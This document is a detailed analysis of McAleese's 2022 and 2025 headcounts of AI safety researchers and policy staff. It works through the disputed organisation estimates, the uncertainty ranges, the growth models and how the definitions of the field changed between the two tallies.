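| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 | 5–30 | about 3 in one team, 20 in all |
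| Conjecture | 10 | 5–20 | about 20 |
| Center for AI Safety | 10 | 5–14 | 7–10 |
| Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) | 10 | 5–15 | about 9 |
| GoodAI | 10 | 5–15 | not listed |

Thirteen groups, including some of the smaller ones, have comparable figures from both sources. McAleese's estimates for them total 140, and the midpoints of Thomas and Eli's total 160. OpenAI and Conjecture account for the whole difference, because the smaller disagreements cancel out. All 13 of Thomas and Eli's figures fall within McAleese's ranges, although Conjecture's is at the upper limit.

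The estimates agree fairly well for the named organisations, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between people with separate backgrounds, because all three estimators knew the same research community and could read the same websites. Thomas and Eli said that they were not very familiar with most academic alignment work and had included only a few academics, so the comparison cannot reveal many missing university researchers. It does show that both of McAleese's tables omit Ought, an organisation on Thomas and Eli's list that had 10 employees and worked on supervising how AI systems reach their answers.

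### The people in "Other"

The largest row is "Other", with 80 people, or 29% of the technical total. It covers independent researchers, trainees and students. McAleese's examples include the independent researcher John Wentworth, participants in SERI MATS and a similar programme called Refine, and Marius Hobbhahn, who was then a student and later headed Apollo Research.

McAleese first counted the authors who posted on the Alignment Forum. After Kwa pointed out that many of the top authors were already counted under their employers, McAleese looked up everyone who had posted in roughly the previous six months and kept only those who did not work at a listed organisation. This manual check removes most of the double counting, but it does not show how many hours these people worked.

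In McAleese's model of posting habits, about 80 of a little over 100 authors posted only once in six months. Even if every author with several posts belonged in "Other", more than half the people in that row would have posted only once. Some of them were surely full-time researchers who publish rarely, such as PhD students in the middle of a long project. Others may have had a different job. If the 80 people in the row worked half time on average, the row would fall to 40 FTE and the technical total to 237.

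Counting trainees raises the same problem. Kwa thought that SERI MATS had about 31 fellows that summer. If each spent three months on the programme and then left AI safety, they would add up to about 8 FTE over the year, but a count of everyone active in the summer would include all 31.

### Deciding who counts at an organisation

Readers disputed many of the rows, and McAleese kept revising the tables, so the totals of 277 and 86 include several rounds of corrections. One of the widest disagreements was over CHAI, which McAleese originally listed with 30 researchers. A commenter on LessWrong, where McAleese had also posted the tally, looked through CHAI's staff and found two researchers and six research fellows. Only two or three of the fellows seemed to be doing alignment research. One of the two researchers, Andrew Critch, was also one of the two people at Encultured AI, which had its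 own row. Including CHAI's leader, Stuart Russell, the commenter estimated about six in total.

McAleese went back to CHAI's website and counted 40 people, made up of the same eight researchers and fellows, 21 graduate students and 11 interns. McAleese still lowered the estimate from 30 to 25, doubting that all 40 worked there full time and suspecting that the Alignment Forum count already included some of them. Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, thought that many people on the website did no AI safety research but that definitely more than five did.

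Students and interns make up 32 of the 40, so whether to count them explains most of the gap between 25 and six. There is a good case for including the graduate students, since PhD students do much of the research in any university lab. Leaving them out would also affect several smaller rows, such as David Krueger's lab, which Thomas and Eli describe as seven students and McAleese estimates at seven. The case for interns is weaker if they stay only for a summer. Deciding whether to count students would not resolve the whole disagreement, because the commenter also judged that several of the fellows weren't doing alignment research at all.

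The LessWrong commenter also questioned the count for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, putting it at perhaps four people. McAleese found 12, of whom nine were research scholars, doctoral students or affiliates, and one worked on governance rather than technical research. McAleese kept the estimate at 10 but lowered both ends of the range. Using the commenter's numbers for both CHAI and Oxford would reduce the technical total by 9%, from 277 to 252.

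The commenter doubted that MIRI had 15 full-time researchers. McAleese found one leader and nine research staff on its website and reduced the estimate to 10. Leech had heard that MIRI employed more researchers than its website showed, but Thomas and Eli counted only 11.

The original table also listed about five people each at Google Brain, then Google's other main AI research group, and at Meta. When the commenter asked who they were, McAleese had very little information and deleted both rows. That was reasonable if the numbers were guesses, but it left McAleese's range with no allowance for researchers at Google Brain or Meta, although nobody had shown that there were none.

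The commenter asked whether McAleese was counting engineers as researchers, noting that FAR had four research scientists and five research engineers, while Redwood Research hardly distinguished between the two. McAleese counted both. A strict definition of "researcher" would have reduced FAR's count from ten to four, even though FAR said it expected everyone on a project to help shape the research.

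A commenter called Mauricio objected to GoodAI being listed as a non-technical organisation, because its research plans didn't mention policy or governance. McAleese moved it to the technical table, where it is listed with 10 people. In February 2023 McAleese also added two university groups that jskatt had asked about, one at Carnegie Mellon with three people and one in Prague with two.

Much of the criticism on LessWrong was that the numbers were too high, but the revisions did not make the technical total smaller overall. Several older figures survive in the table that McAleese used to model growth, which adds up to 237. To get from there to 277:

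- CHAI and MIRI lose five people each.
- The 50 people in the Alignment Forum row become the 80 in "Other", which also absorbed a separate row for independent researchers.
- GoodAI, a group at MIT and the groups at Carnegie Mellon and in Prague add 20.

The commenters spent most of their effort on organisations whose numbers they could check against staff pages, but counting the people not listed on a staff page changed the total much more.

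### How wide the range should be

McAleese gave each row a lower and an upper bound, meant as a 95% interval, and then added up the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately to get a range of 99 to 558 technical researchers. That range is wider than a 95% interval for the total unless the errors in all the rows move together. If each row has a 1 in 40 chance of being below its lower bound, and the errors are independent, the chance that two particular rows are both that low is 1 in 1,600. For the total to be as low as 99 with no row below its bound, all 22 rows would have to be at their lower bounds.

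A better range depends on how closely the errors are related. Let d be the distance from a row's estimate to its bound, and suppose that the errors in any two rows have the same correlation, ρ. The distance D from the total to its own bound is then approximately given by

D² = (1 − ρ) × (sum of the d²) + ρ × (sum of the d)²

The lower distances add up to 178 and their squares to 5,416. The upper distances add up to 281 and their squares to 9,485. Treating the two sides separately gives these ranges around 277:

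| Correlation between errors | Range for technical researchers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 203 to 374 |
| 0.2 | 174 to 430 |
| 0.5 | 141 to 487 |
| 1 | 99 to 558 |

The correlation is probably well above zero, because a single decision about whom to include can affect many rows. "Other" and the university groups, not counting Oxford, make up 138 of the 277, and excluding students and trainees would lower nearly all of these rows. But the correlation is also well below 1, because misjudging the size of Conjecture, for instance, has no bearing on whether Redwood Research has 12 people or 15. McAleese's total for 13 groups closely matches Thomas and Eli's, which fits this, since at least some of the errors seem to cancel.

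Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the "Other" row. If the rows' errors are independent, knowing that row exactly would narrow the range from 203–374 to about 242–345. Stein-Perlman had suggested that a better estimate of the number of independent researchers was important and feasible. A few days later McAleese rebuilt the row by hand, but its range was still wide, at 15 to 150. McAleese labelled only 12 of the 22 rows "high" confidence, and those rows contain less than a third of the people.

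In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) used the tally as one of three inputs to the 80,000 Hours figure. After slightly changing how McAleese categorised the organisations, Hilton gave a mean of 267 technical FTE and a 90% interval of 110 to 552. That interval is almost as wide as McAleese's 99 to 558, so Hilton probably also assumed that the errors rise and fall together. Hilton meant to exclude people who were still building their skills, but the mean is only 10 below McAleese's, so most of the students and trainees probably stayed in.

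None of these ranges accounts for organisations missing from the list. Counting them could only raise the total, so the upper end of a narrow range is less reliable than the lower end.

### The growth model

McAleese also estimated how the number of technical researchers had changed since 2000, using only the year each group began and its size in 2022. McAleese assumed that every group grew linearly from zero, so for a group that began in year f and had n people in 2022, the estimate for year t is n × (t − f) / (2022 − f).

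The formula gives 5 people in 2017 and 10 in 2018 for CHAI, which began in 2016 and has 30 people in this older table. Someone who worked there quickly counted the equivalent of 8 to 11 alignment researchers for 2018, so the straight line fits CHAI well, at least up to 2018.

Applying the formula to all 18 groups in the table gives these totals:

| Year | Technical researchers in the model |
|---|---|
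| 2010 | 10 |
| 2017 | 39 |
| 2021 | 137 |
| 2022 | 237 |

The 2017 figure is close to Todd's guess of about 30. McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the model's yearly totals and found growth of about 28% a year since 2000. The totals in the table grow faster between 2017 and 2022, by 43% a year, and they rise by 73% in the final year.

Much of that final jump comes from how the model handles new groups. Six groups that began in 2022 appear at full size in that year, adding 40 people. Another three, which began in 2021, go from zero to full size in one year, adding 29. Many of these people had presumably worked on AI safety elsewhere before, in which case the model dates their entry into the field too late.

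The model also leaves out organisations that closed before 2022 and cannot show that a group has shrunk. Both omissions make the field look too small in the past and its growth too fast. But the model counts safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI from the founding of each company, which makes the early numbers too high if the safety teams came later. McAleese guessed the starting years for three university labs, but found that the results did not depend much on them.

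McAleese extended the fitted curve to predict that the number of technical researchers would rise from about 200 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2028. The starting figure is lower than the tally of 277 because it comes from the curve, which is also below the model's total for 2022. At exactly 28% growth a year, 200 researchers would become about 880 in 2028 and reach 1,000 about half a year later. If the field started with 300 researchers and grew at the same rate, it would reach 1,000 in 2027.

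McAleese concludes more cautiously that the number will grow from 300 in 2022 to about 1,000 by 2030. That requires growth of only 16% a year, little more than half the fitted rate of 28%. At the fitted rate, the number would reach nearly 2,200 by 2030.

The number of organisations was growing more slowly, at about 14% a year, and McAleese expected it to double from 20 to 40 by 2029. If the number of researchers grew by 28% a year and the number of organisations by 14%, the average organisation would grow by about 12% a year and double in size in six years. Much of the forecast therefore depends on existing groups hiring more people.

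McAleese expected growth to continue because funding from effective altruists had increased and companies would have more money for safety research as AI became commercially valuable. McAleese also expected more capable systems to make the risks easier to take seriously and to give researchers more realistic models to experiment on. These are reasons to expect some growth, but not to expect 28% rather than 16%. McAleese repeated the tally in 2025, about halfway to the date in the faster forecast.

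## The 2025 tally of organisations and the growth it shows

McAleese's new count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, was published in September 2025. It put the field at about 600 FTE in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, 1,100 in total. The unrounded figures three years earlier were 277 and 86. The technical count had slightly more than doubled, growing 30% a year, and the non-technical count had risen almost sixfold.

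Both technical tables list each organisation with a staff estimate, so readers can match them row by row to see how much of the doubling comes from hiring and how much from listing more organisations.

### How McAleese made the count

McAleese found organisations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes up its findings. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research training programme, also shared data on organisations. McAleese then checked each organisation's website, team page, LinkedIn profile and publications, including who had worked on them. The final number for each row was "an intuitive guess based on this information".

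For large AI companies, McAleese relied more on research agendas and publications, and tried to count only teams working full time on safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model).

The 2022 tables had a lower and an upper bound for every row, but the 2025 tables have a single number. McAleese gave CHAI in Berkeley 10 technical FTE, while a commenter called Ben, who works there, estimated 18. Ben added that CHAI's website is an imperfect guide, because some of the people on it don't work on AI safety. In 2022 McAleese had counted 40 people on that website and settled on an estimate of 25. His estimate for CHAI therefore fell by 60% in three years, but much of that drop may come from judging the same kind of staff page differently.

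McAleese has also corrected the post since first publishing it, lowering the count of active technical FTE from 620 to 604. A reader had noticed that Apart Research, which runs research sprints and fellowships, was listed twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese replied that this was a mistake, and Apart now has one row with 30 FTE. The total fell by 16 rather than 20 because the rows in the first version added up to four more than the total printed below them. The corrected rows add up to 629, of which 25 belong to three groups that McAleese marks as closed in 2024. Given errors of this size, the difference between 604 and 600 is not meaningful.

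Adding up the active rows by McAleese's categories gives:

| Category | FTE |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evals (tests of what AI models can do and how they behave) | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 |
| Everything else | 110 |

McAleese lists language-model safety among the three largest categories by FTE, but evals have more FTEs in these rows. Each organisation has only one category, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, whatever they work on. The small categories include some of the field's older specialities. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what ideal reasoners would do, has only eight people, because McAleese treats MIRI's technical side as closed and lists MIRI as an advocacy organisation from 2024.

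About 88 of the 604 are at organisations that largely train, host or support other researchers: Apart, MATS, Constellation, the London Initiative for AI Safety, PIBBSS and a student team at Harvard. McAleese doesn't separate permanent staff from fellows in these rows, so the new tally leaves open whether to count trainees. He may also have counted some fellows again in the row for the group that supervises them.

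### Where the extra people came from

The technical total rose by 327 between the two tallies. Matching the rows breaks the rise down as follows:

| Rows | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" (independent researchers, trainees and students) | 80 | no row | −80 |
| The 21 named groups in the 2022 tally | 197 | 223 | +26 |
| Groups dated 2021 or earlier that the 2022 tally left out | 0 | 96 | +96 |
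| Groups dated 2022 that the 2022 tally left out | 0 | 47 | +47 |
| New groups dated 2023 or later | 0 | 238 | +238 |
| Total | 277 | 604 | +327 |

The 21 groups that McAleese had already listed grew by only 13% in three years, or about 4% a year. All of that growth came from Apart, which went from 4 people to 30. The other 20 groups totalled 193 people in both tallies. Using either of Apart's original rows instead of the corrected one would give the 21 groups 203 or 233 people.

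The figure stayed at 193, but the counts for individual organisations changed considerably. Anthropic grew from 15 people to 40, and David Krueger's university group from 7 to 15. The Future of Humanity Institute and Sam Bowman's group at New York University closed, and Encultured AI is missing from the new table. These three and MIRI's technical work account for 30 of the people in the 2022 tally.

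The average organisation stayed almost the same size, with 9.4 people per named group in 2022 and 9.2 in 2025, because most of the new groups are small. McAleese's 2022 forecast had implied that the average would grow by about 12% a year.

The 238 people at new groups dated 2023 or later are the best evidence of real growth, since McAleese could not have listed these groups in 2022. Five of the 29 groups employ 60% of these people:

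- the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, with 50
- METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, with 31
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, with 29
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, with 19
- Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI models, with 15

Some of these people were already in the field. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, was one of McAleese's examples of someone in the "Other" row in 2022. Moving a person from that row to a new organisation doesn't enlarge the field, but the organisation's whole staff still appears as an addition to the list.

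The 2025 table has no equivalent of "Other". Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy each have a one-person row, but other independent researchers are counted only if they belong to a listed group. McAleese told Ben that a new "other" category might be worth adding. If there were still about 80 such people in 2025, the technical total would be 684.

### Organisations that were there all along

Twenty groups in the new table, with 143 people, date from 2022 or earlier but were not in the 2022 technical tally. McAleese had counted some of them in 2022, with people in the MATS programme under "Other" and Epoch AI, a forecasting organisation, in the non-technical table. But most were added because McAleese searched more widely or applied a looser definition.

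The Stanford Center for AI Safety is the clearest case of a looser definition. The table lists it with 20 FTE and a founding date of 2018. Leech had cited it in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* as a university centre whose research was relevant to long-term safety even though it made "zero mention" of alignment or artificial general intelligence. Leech saw it as the kind of adjacent work that the academic model was meant to capture, while McAleese now counts it as part of the field.

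The Stanford Center for AI Safety has since added "alignment with human values" to its vision, but its research still covers a wide range of engineering. Its *Our People* page lists 49 postdocs, research fellows and graduate students with their interests. Two mention AI alignment, and three more work on the safety, safeguards or failures of language models. Four work on positioning or navigation on the Moon, and many others work on robots, aircraft and the formal verification of software. Twenty FTE is a reasonable estimate if AI safety includes making autonomous machines reliable. Under McAleese's 2022 definition, which excluded the safety of self-driving cars, a figure below ten would be easier to defend.

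In reply to a reader's question, McAleese said that the new tally covered both misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals people did not intend) and misuse, and that the organisations worked on alignment, security, interpretability and evals. Five AI security groups have 21 people in total. Removing these and the Stanford centre would lower the total from 604 to 563, so the wider definition adds fewer people to the tally than the longer list of organisations does.

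The estimated growth rate depends on how many people these older groups employed in 2022, which neither tally records. The table below shows the rate under several assumptions.

| Comparison | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two totals as they stand | 277 | 604 | 30% |
| Without "Other" in 2022 | 197 | 604 | 45% |
| Without "Other", adding the 20 older groups to 2022 at their 2025 size | 340 | 604 | 21% |
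| The same, at half their 2025 size | 269 | 604 | 31% |
| Only the 21 groups in the 2022 tally | 197 | 223 | 4% |

The 45% estimate is too high because it counts the older groups as new. The 21% estimate is probably too low because it includes no growth in those groups. The 4% estimate leaves out every new organisation, where most of the growth happened. If the older groups were half their current size, which is only a guess, adding 80 independent researchers to both years would give 25%. A rate of 20% to 35% a year therefore seems reasonable for technical work, and the field probably grew by 70% to 150% over the three years.

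### Testing the old forecast

McAleese compared the new count with the curve fitted in 2022, which predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025. The actual count, 604, is 25% above the prediction. McAleese gives the error as about 20%, which is the gap divided by the actual count.

The 2025 count of 604 exceeds the forecast of 484, but the field did not necessarily grow faster than expected, because the forecast came from the shorter list. Removing the groups dated 2021 or earlier that McAleese left out in 2022 reduces the count to 508, and also removing those dated 2022 reduces it to 461. The forecast lies between these two figures. But the old curve included 50 people from the Alignment Forum, who have no row in the new count. Adding them gives a comparable figure of 511 to 558, which is 6% to 15% above the forecast. The forecast was good for a model with such crude assumptions, although it predicted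 steady growth within organisations and most of the growth came from new ones.

At 28% growth a year, 484 people in 2025 would become about 1,015 in 2028, in line with McAleese's forecast of 1,000 by that year. Starting from 604, the field would need to grow only 18% a year to reach 1,000 in 2028, and about 11% a year to reach it by 2030, McAleese's more cautious forecast.

In the comments, McAleese suggested that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem, citing roughly 3,000 researchers on the Human Genome Project and 2,000 on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. McAleese got these figures from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough. McAleese also noted that the choice of comparison matters a lot, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 FTE and discovering the law of gravitation took one. Another commenter agreed that a few thousand might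 be enough but thought having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

### Giving past years today's staff

McAleese also estimated the size of the field in every year since 2010. No one recorded most organisations' staff numbers over that period, so the estimates depend on current staff numbers and an assumption about how they changed over time. In 2022, McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown linearly from zero, and in 2025 that each had always been its current size.

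The table lists Google DeepMind, for example, with 30 people and a founding date of 2010, so the 2025 rule counts 30 safety researchers there in 2010. The 2022 rule counts none there in 2010 and 10 in 2015.

The two rules produce different histories when applied to the corrected 2025 table. The right-hand column assumes that the three closed groups grew until 2024.

| Year | 2025 rule (constant staff) | 2022 rule (straight line) |
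|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 7 |
| 2015 | 56 | 22 |
| 2016 | 108 | 26 |
| 2020 | 154 | 70 |
| 2022 | 386 | 132 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |

Daniel, a commenter who was around the field in 2015, thought that year's figure was too high and remembered at most 30 people doing what Daniel would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed and attributed the error to the assumption that staff numbers stayed constant. The straight-line estimate of 22 is consistent with Daniel's memory.

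The total then almost doubles in 2016, because five groups are dated to that year and all 52 of their people are counted from the start. Two of these are the university groups led by Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger, with 24 people between them. McAleese had guessed their starting dates, which made little difference to the 2022 model but matters more in the 2025 tally, where moving a group's start by one year adds or removes its entire staff for that year.

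The new constant-staff rule also lowers the growth rate, because it raises the starting figure while the final total is 604 under either rule. McAleese's exponential fit gives growth of 21% a year in technical FTE and 24% in the number of organisations. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the yearly FTE totals gives the same 21% under the constant-staff rule, but 31% under the straight-line rule. Both fits use the same organisations, dates and current staff numbers, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about past staff numbers.

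McAleese counted 277 people in 2022, whereas the constant-staff rule gives 386 for that year and the straight-line growth rule gives 132. Real organisations often grow quickly and then level off, as McAleese pointed out to Daniel, so their history probably lies between the two rules. Under the constant-staff rule, a group affects the total only when it opens or closes, so the fitted 21% measures how quickly people founded organisations, weighted by the size of those organisations today, and does not include hiring at existing groups.

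Another reader estimated that the workforce developing AI capabilities was growing by 30% to 40% a year and concluded that technical safety was growing a bit more slowly. That seems right if technical safety is growing by 21% a year, but at 31% the difference almost disappears. The conclusion may still be correct, but McAleese's fit is not good evidence for it.

Someone else asked whether growth was slowing, since the last points on the graph looked more like the top of an S-curve than an exponential. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the data did not yet include every organisation that would be founded in 2025. That explains a low figure for 2025, but 2024 also looks weak, with 83 people in groups dated to that year compared with 136 for 2023. Much of this gap comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, without whose 50 people the 2023 figure would be 86. Young organisations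 have also had less time to hire, which the constant-staff rule doesn't adjust for. If the 2024 groups keep growing, a future tally using the same rule will show a larger field in 2024 than this one does.

Two months later, Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* put growth in "deployed research talent" at 25% a year, compared with 80% for applications to MATS fellowships and 120% for applications to mentor fellows. The 25% fits the range above but only weakly confirms it, because Kidd had supplied data for McAleese's tally and his post links to it. The growth in applications suggests that interest in the work is growing much faster than the number of people doing it. Kidd blamed a shortage of training programmes and of people willing to found organisations, though he acknowledged a conflict of interest because he runs a training programme.

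### Safety researchers outside safety organisations

Ben's main objection to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* was that it measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations" and presented this as the number working on AI safety. Ben knew from experience that groups that don't call themselves AI safety groups do a lot of the technical safety research at universities, and expected the same elsewhere. The tally also includes some people at safety organisations who do other work, but Ben thought the people it missed outnumbered them.

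McAleese agreed that the number of people at AI safety organisations was a proxy for the size of the field. As an example of someone the tally would miss, McAleese described a language-model researcher who splits the week between testing models on ordinary benchmarks and developing alignment methods. Ben replied that there were also researchers who worked almost entirely on safety but did not use the label or belong to a safety organisation. Counting McAleese's researcher requires estimating how that person divides the week, whereas Ben's researchers would each add a whole FTE if someone could find them.

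The tally includes about a dozen university groups, but many are easier to find because they have a well-known professor or use "AI safety" in their name. Ben noted that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 people, is the only Chinese entry in the technical table. Ben also suggested looking at American "responsible AI" initiatives, such as one at Carnegie Mellon University, although whether these belong depends on the definition of AI safety. The post doesn't explain how McAleese decided what counted as AI safety, and Ben asked for those guidelines and a description of how McAleese collected the data.

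Another reader thought dozens more organisations did at least some AI safety work and sent a list. McAleese had not come across those organisations and promised to work on adding them. Gemini Deep Research and web searches had evidently missed groups that someone in the field could name.

One commenter tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. McAleese's 2022 graph showed fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, and the new one showed more than 100. The commenter suggested that McAleese kept discovering people who had already been working on safety for years. If that pattern continued, the true number of technical FTE was probably 50% to 100% higher than the current count, or about 900 to 1,200.

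McAleese offered two explanations for the higher historical figures: the new list had more organisations, and the rule for estimating past years had changed. The rule change explains almost all of the increase for 2016. The 2022 model's formula gives 25 people with the old table and 26 with the new one. The constant-staff rule raises this to 108, but 104 of them are at groups already in the 2022 tally, so the increase is not evidence that McAleese had been missing people.

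The 20 older groups provide a better test. Without MATS and Epoch, which the 2022 tally covered in other rows, they have 118 people, or 43% of the 277 in that tally. If they were half their present size in 2022, the share would be 21%. If the 2025 tally missed a similar share, the true technical total would be about 730 to 860. This is lower than the commenter's range, but it allows only for the kind of organisation that McAleese later found. The commenter's range could still be right for a count that also included the independent researchers who used to be in "Other" and the academics Ben had in mind.

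One reader asked for a 2026 edition, but McAleese does not appear to have published one.

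## Counting governance, policy and government staff

McAleese's non-technical count grew from 86 people in 2022 to about 500 in 2025, much faster than his technical count. It is also harder to decide whom to include in the non-technical count, because many think tanks and ethics institutes work on AI topics besides catastrophic risk, and government officials apply rules that lawmakers wrote for several purposes. McAleese considered his 2022 non-technical figure less accurate than the technical one, partly because technical research is more clearly defined and partly because he had spent less effort researching the non-technical table.

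### The 2022 dispute

The first version of that table came to 93 researchers. Mauricio, the commenter who objected to GoodAI's place in it, argued for about 55 and questioned eight rows that held 65 of the 93 people:

| Organisation | First estimate | Mauricio | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 10 | a few | 10 |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) | 10 | 0 | deleted |
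| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | 5 | 0 | deleted |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 10 | a few, together with the next row | 4 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 5 | see above | 3 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | a few at most | 4 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | about 3 | 4 |
| GoodAI | 10 | a few at most | moved to the technical table |
| Total | 65 | about 14 | 25 |

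SERI and BERI were the easiest to settle. Neither seemed to have any full-time researchers, so McAleese deleted both, which removed 15 people.

Mauricio and McAleese disagreed about how many people to count at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Mauricio said that CSET did not focus on AI safety, and had heard from a trusted source that well under 10 of its researchers did. McAleese found a core group of about five researchers and another 20 to 30 people, who had produced over 20 publications that year, about half of them on AI governance. McAleese kept the estimate at 10. Ten is a modest figure if all work on AI governance counts. If only work aimed at catastrophic risk counts, the number of publications is weak evidence for the estimate, because a paper on export controls for AI chips could be about military competition, catastrophic risk or both.

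The two Cambridge centres, Leverhulme and CSER, share some people. CSER's website listed many affiliates, advisers and co-founders but only about three research staff. Leverhulme's page on the subject listed five people, but Mauricio had already counted one of them at CSER and thought another did not work on safety. McAleese found 21 research fellows at Leverhulme, many of whom worked at other organisations, and lowered the estimate from 10 to 5 and then to 4.

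Mauricio questioned the count for the Future of Life Institute because it seemed to do more policy work and fieldbuilding than research, and its website named only about two researchers. McAleese counted five people working on AI policy and governance there and settled on an estimate of four. The disagreement over Epoch was mainly about working hours. Mauricio had heard that it had about three full-time equivalents, another commenter thought it had at least five, and McAleese chose four, counting each part-time employee as half.

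These changes alone would have reduced the total from 93 to 53. It went back up to 86 because McAleese also made some additions:

- eight people at the research organisation Rethink Priorities and five at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, all of whom were in Mauricio's 55
- five more policy staff each at OpenAI and DeepMind
- a new "Other" row with 10 people

The final figure counts 31 more people than Mauricio's, but only 11 of them are in the rows the two of them had argued about. The other 20 are in the company rows and "Other". Mauricio later said "Other" should be about 4. Using that number and the final company figures would raise Mauricio's total to 69.

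McAleese again added up the rows' lower and upper bounds, which gave a range of 41 to 203. The rows' errors are clearly related, since a stricter view of what counts as safety lowers the figures for CSET, Leverhulme and the Future of Life Institute together. If the errors were independent, the range would be about 70 to 128, which would exclude 55 and 69.

### What makes up the 2025 figure

The 2025 table lists 45 organisations with 489 FTE, and a later version of the tally has 49 organisations with 500. Matching the 489 against the 2022 table gives this breakdown:

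| Rows | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" | 10 | no row | −10 |
| The 12 organisations named in 2022 | 76 | 166 | +90 |
| Ten organisations that existed before 2022 but were not in that tally | 0 | 107 | +107 |
| 23 organisations dated 2022 or later | 0 | 216 | +216 |
| Total | 86 | 489 | +403 |

The 12 organisations that McAleese had already named more than doubled in total size, whereas the named technical groups barely grew. The Centre for the Governance of AI went from 10 to 40 people, Leverhulme from 4 to 25 and Epoch from 4 to 20, which together account for 67 of the 90 extra people. OpenAI, DeepMind, CSER and two smaller groups have the same numbers in both tables.

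As on the technical side, the people at older organisations that McAleese had left out are weak evidence of growth. The largest of these organisations are The Future Society (18 people), the AI Objectives Institute (16), the Ada Lovelace Institute (15) and the AI Now Institute (15).

Most of the 216 people at newer organisations are probably new to the count, but five are at MIRI, which was founded in 2000, and another five are at the Center for AI Safety. The Center had 10 people in the 2022 technical table and now has five in each table, so splitting its staff between the tables added nobody to the field.

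The definition has also widened. The 2022 category covered only research, but the 2025 table includes 79 FTE at organisations it labels as advocacy, including 20 at the campaign group PauseAI and 10 at the Future of Life Institute. Mauricio had counted few of the institute's staff because it focused on policy and fieldbuilding.

How fast the field grew depends mostly on how the older organisations and the government bodies are treated:

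| Comparison | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two totals as they stand | 86 | 489 | 78% |
| Only the 12 organisations named in 2022 | 76 | 166 | 30% |
| All organisations, adding the ten older ones to 2022 at half their 2025 size | 130 | 489 | 56% |
| The same, at their full 2025 size | 183 | 489 | 39% |
| The same, at full size, without three government bodies | 183 | 404 | 30% |

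The most reasonable estimate seems to be that the whole group grew by 40% to 55% a year, roughly tripling or quadrupling in three years rather than growing almost sixfold. Technical work grew more slowly, at 20% to 35% a year, and the government bodies account for much of the difference.

The figures don't support one reader's conclusion from the 2025 tally that governance had been growing more slowly than technical safety, even in the last three years. Even under McAleese's constant-staff rule, which gives 294 non-technical FTE for 2022, non-technical work has since grown 18% a year, compared with 16% for technical work.

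McAleese also wrote that a straight line fits the non-technical data well and implies growth of about 30% a year. But a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. A line fitted to the yearly totals in the table adds about 33 FTE a year, which is 18% of the 2018 total but 7% of the 2025 total.

### Institutes that study many AI topics

A commenter called Sean, who works at Leverhulme, objected to the estimate of 25 FTE for the centre. It covers a very broad range of AI governance, ethics and humanities topics, and Sean thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant to governing transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff focused on AI safety, might have overestimated in some cases, and could lower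 Leverhulme's figure.

Counting only the relevant quarter of Leverhulme's 25 people, about 6, would mean that it grew from 4 people to 6 instead of 25, and that the 12 organisations named in 2022 grew by 25% a year instead of 30%. Part of that quarter belongs to a group that mainly tests and benchmarks AI systems, which could just as well go in the technical table.

Sean expected the same problem with other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which studies how data and AI affect people and society. A similar question arises with the AI Now Institute in New York, which is known for its work on the power of large technology companies. Both existed in 2022, but that year's tally, which used the narrower definition, included neither. Some of their work could still reduce catastrophic risk, for example by making it easier for governments to regulate AI companies. An estimator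 who includes it for that reason is counting indirect contributions, much as Leech did with academic computer science.

Reducing Leverhulme, Ada Lovelace and AI Now to a quarter of their listed size would lower the total by 41, or 8%. The effect is limited because McAleese had already counted only a small fraction of some other institutes, such as the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, which has five FTE in the table.

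### Officials in Europe, Britain and the United States

The largest row in the 2025 table is the European AI Office, with 50 FTE. The office is part of the European Commission and enforces parts of the EU's AI Act. It had more than 100 experts in mid-2025, a year after its launch, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, so McAleese counted at most half of its staff. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, only one of which is called "AI Safety". Others deal with robotics, health and innovation, and the office also promotes the use of AI.

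The staff figures have since become more detailed. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes a parliamentary reply in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, puts the office's total staff at more than 140, including over 40 in the safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together. An estimator could therefore defend about 40, 71 or 140, and McAleese's 50 is near the lower end.

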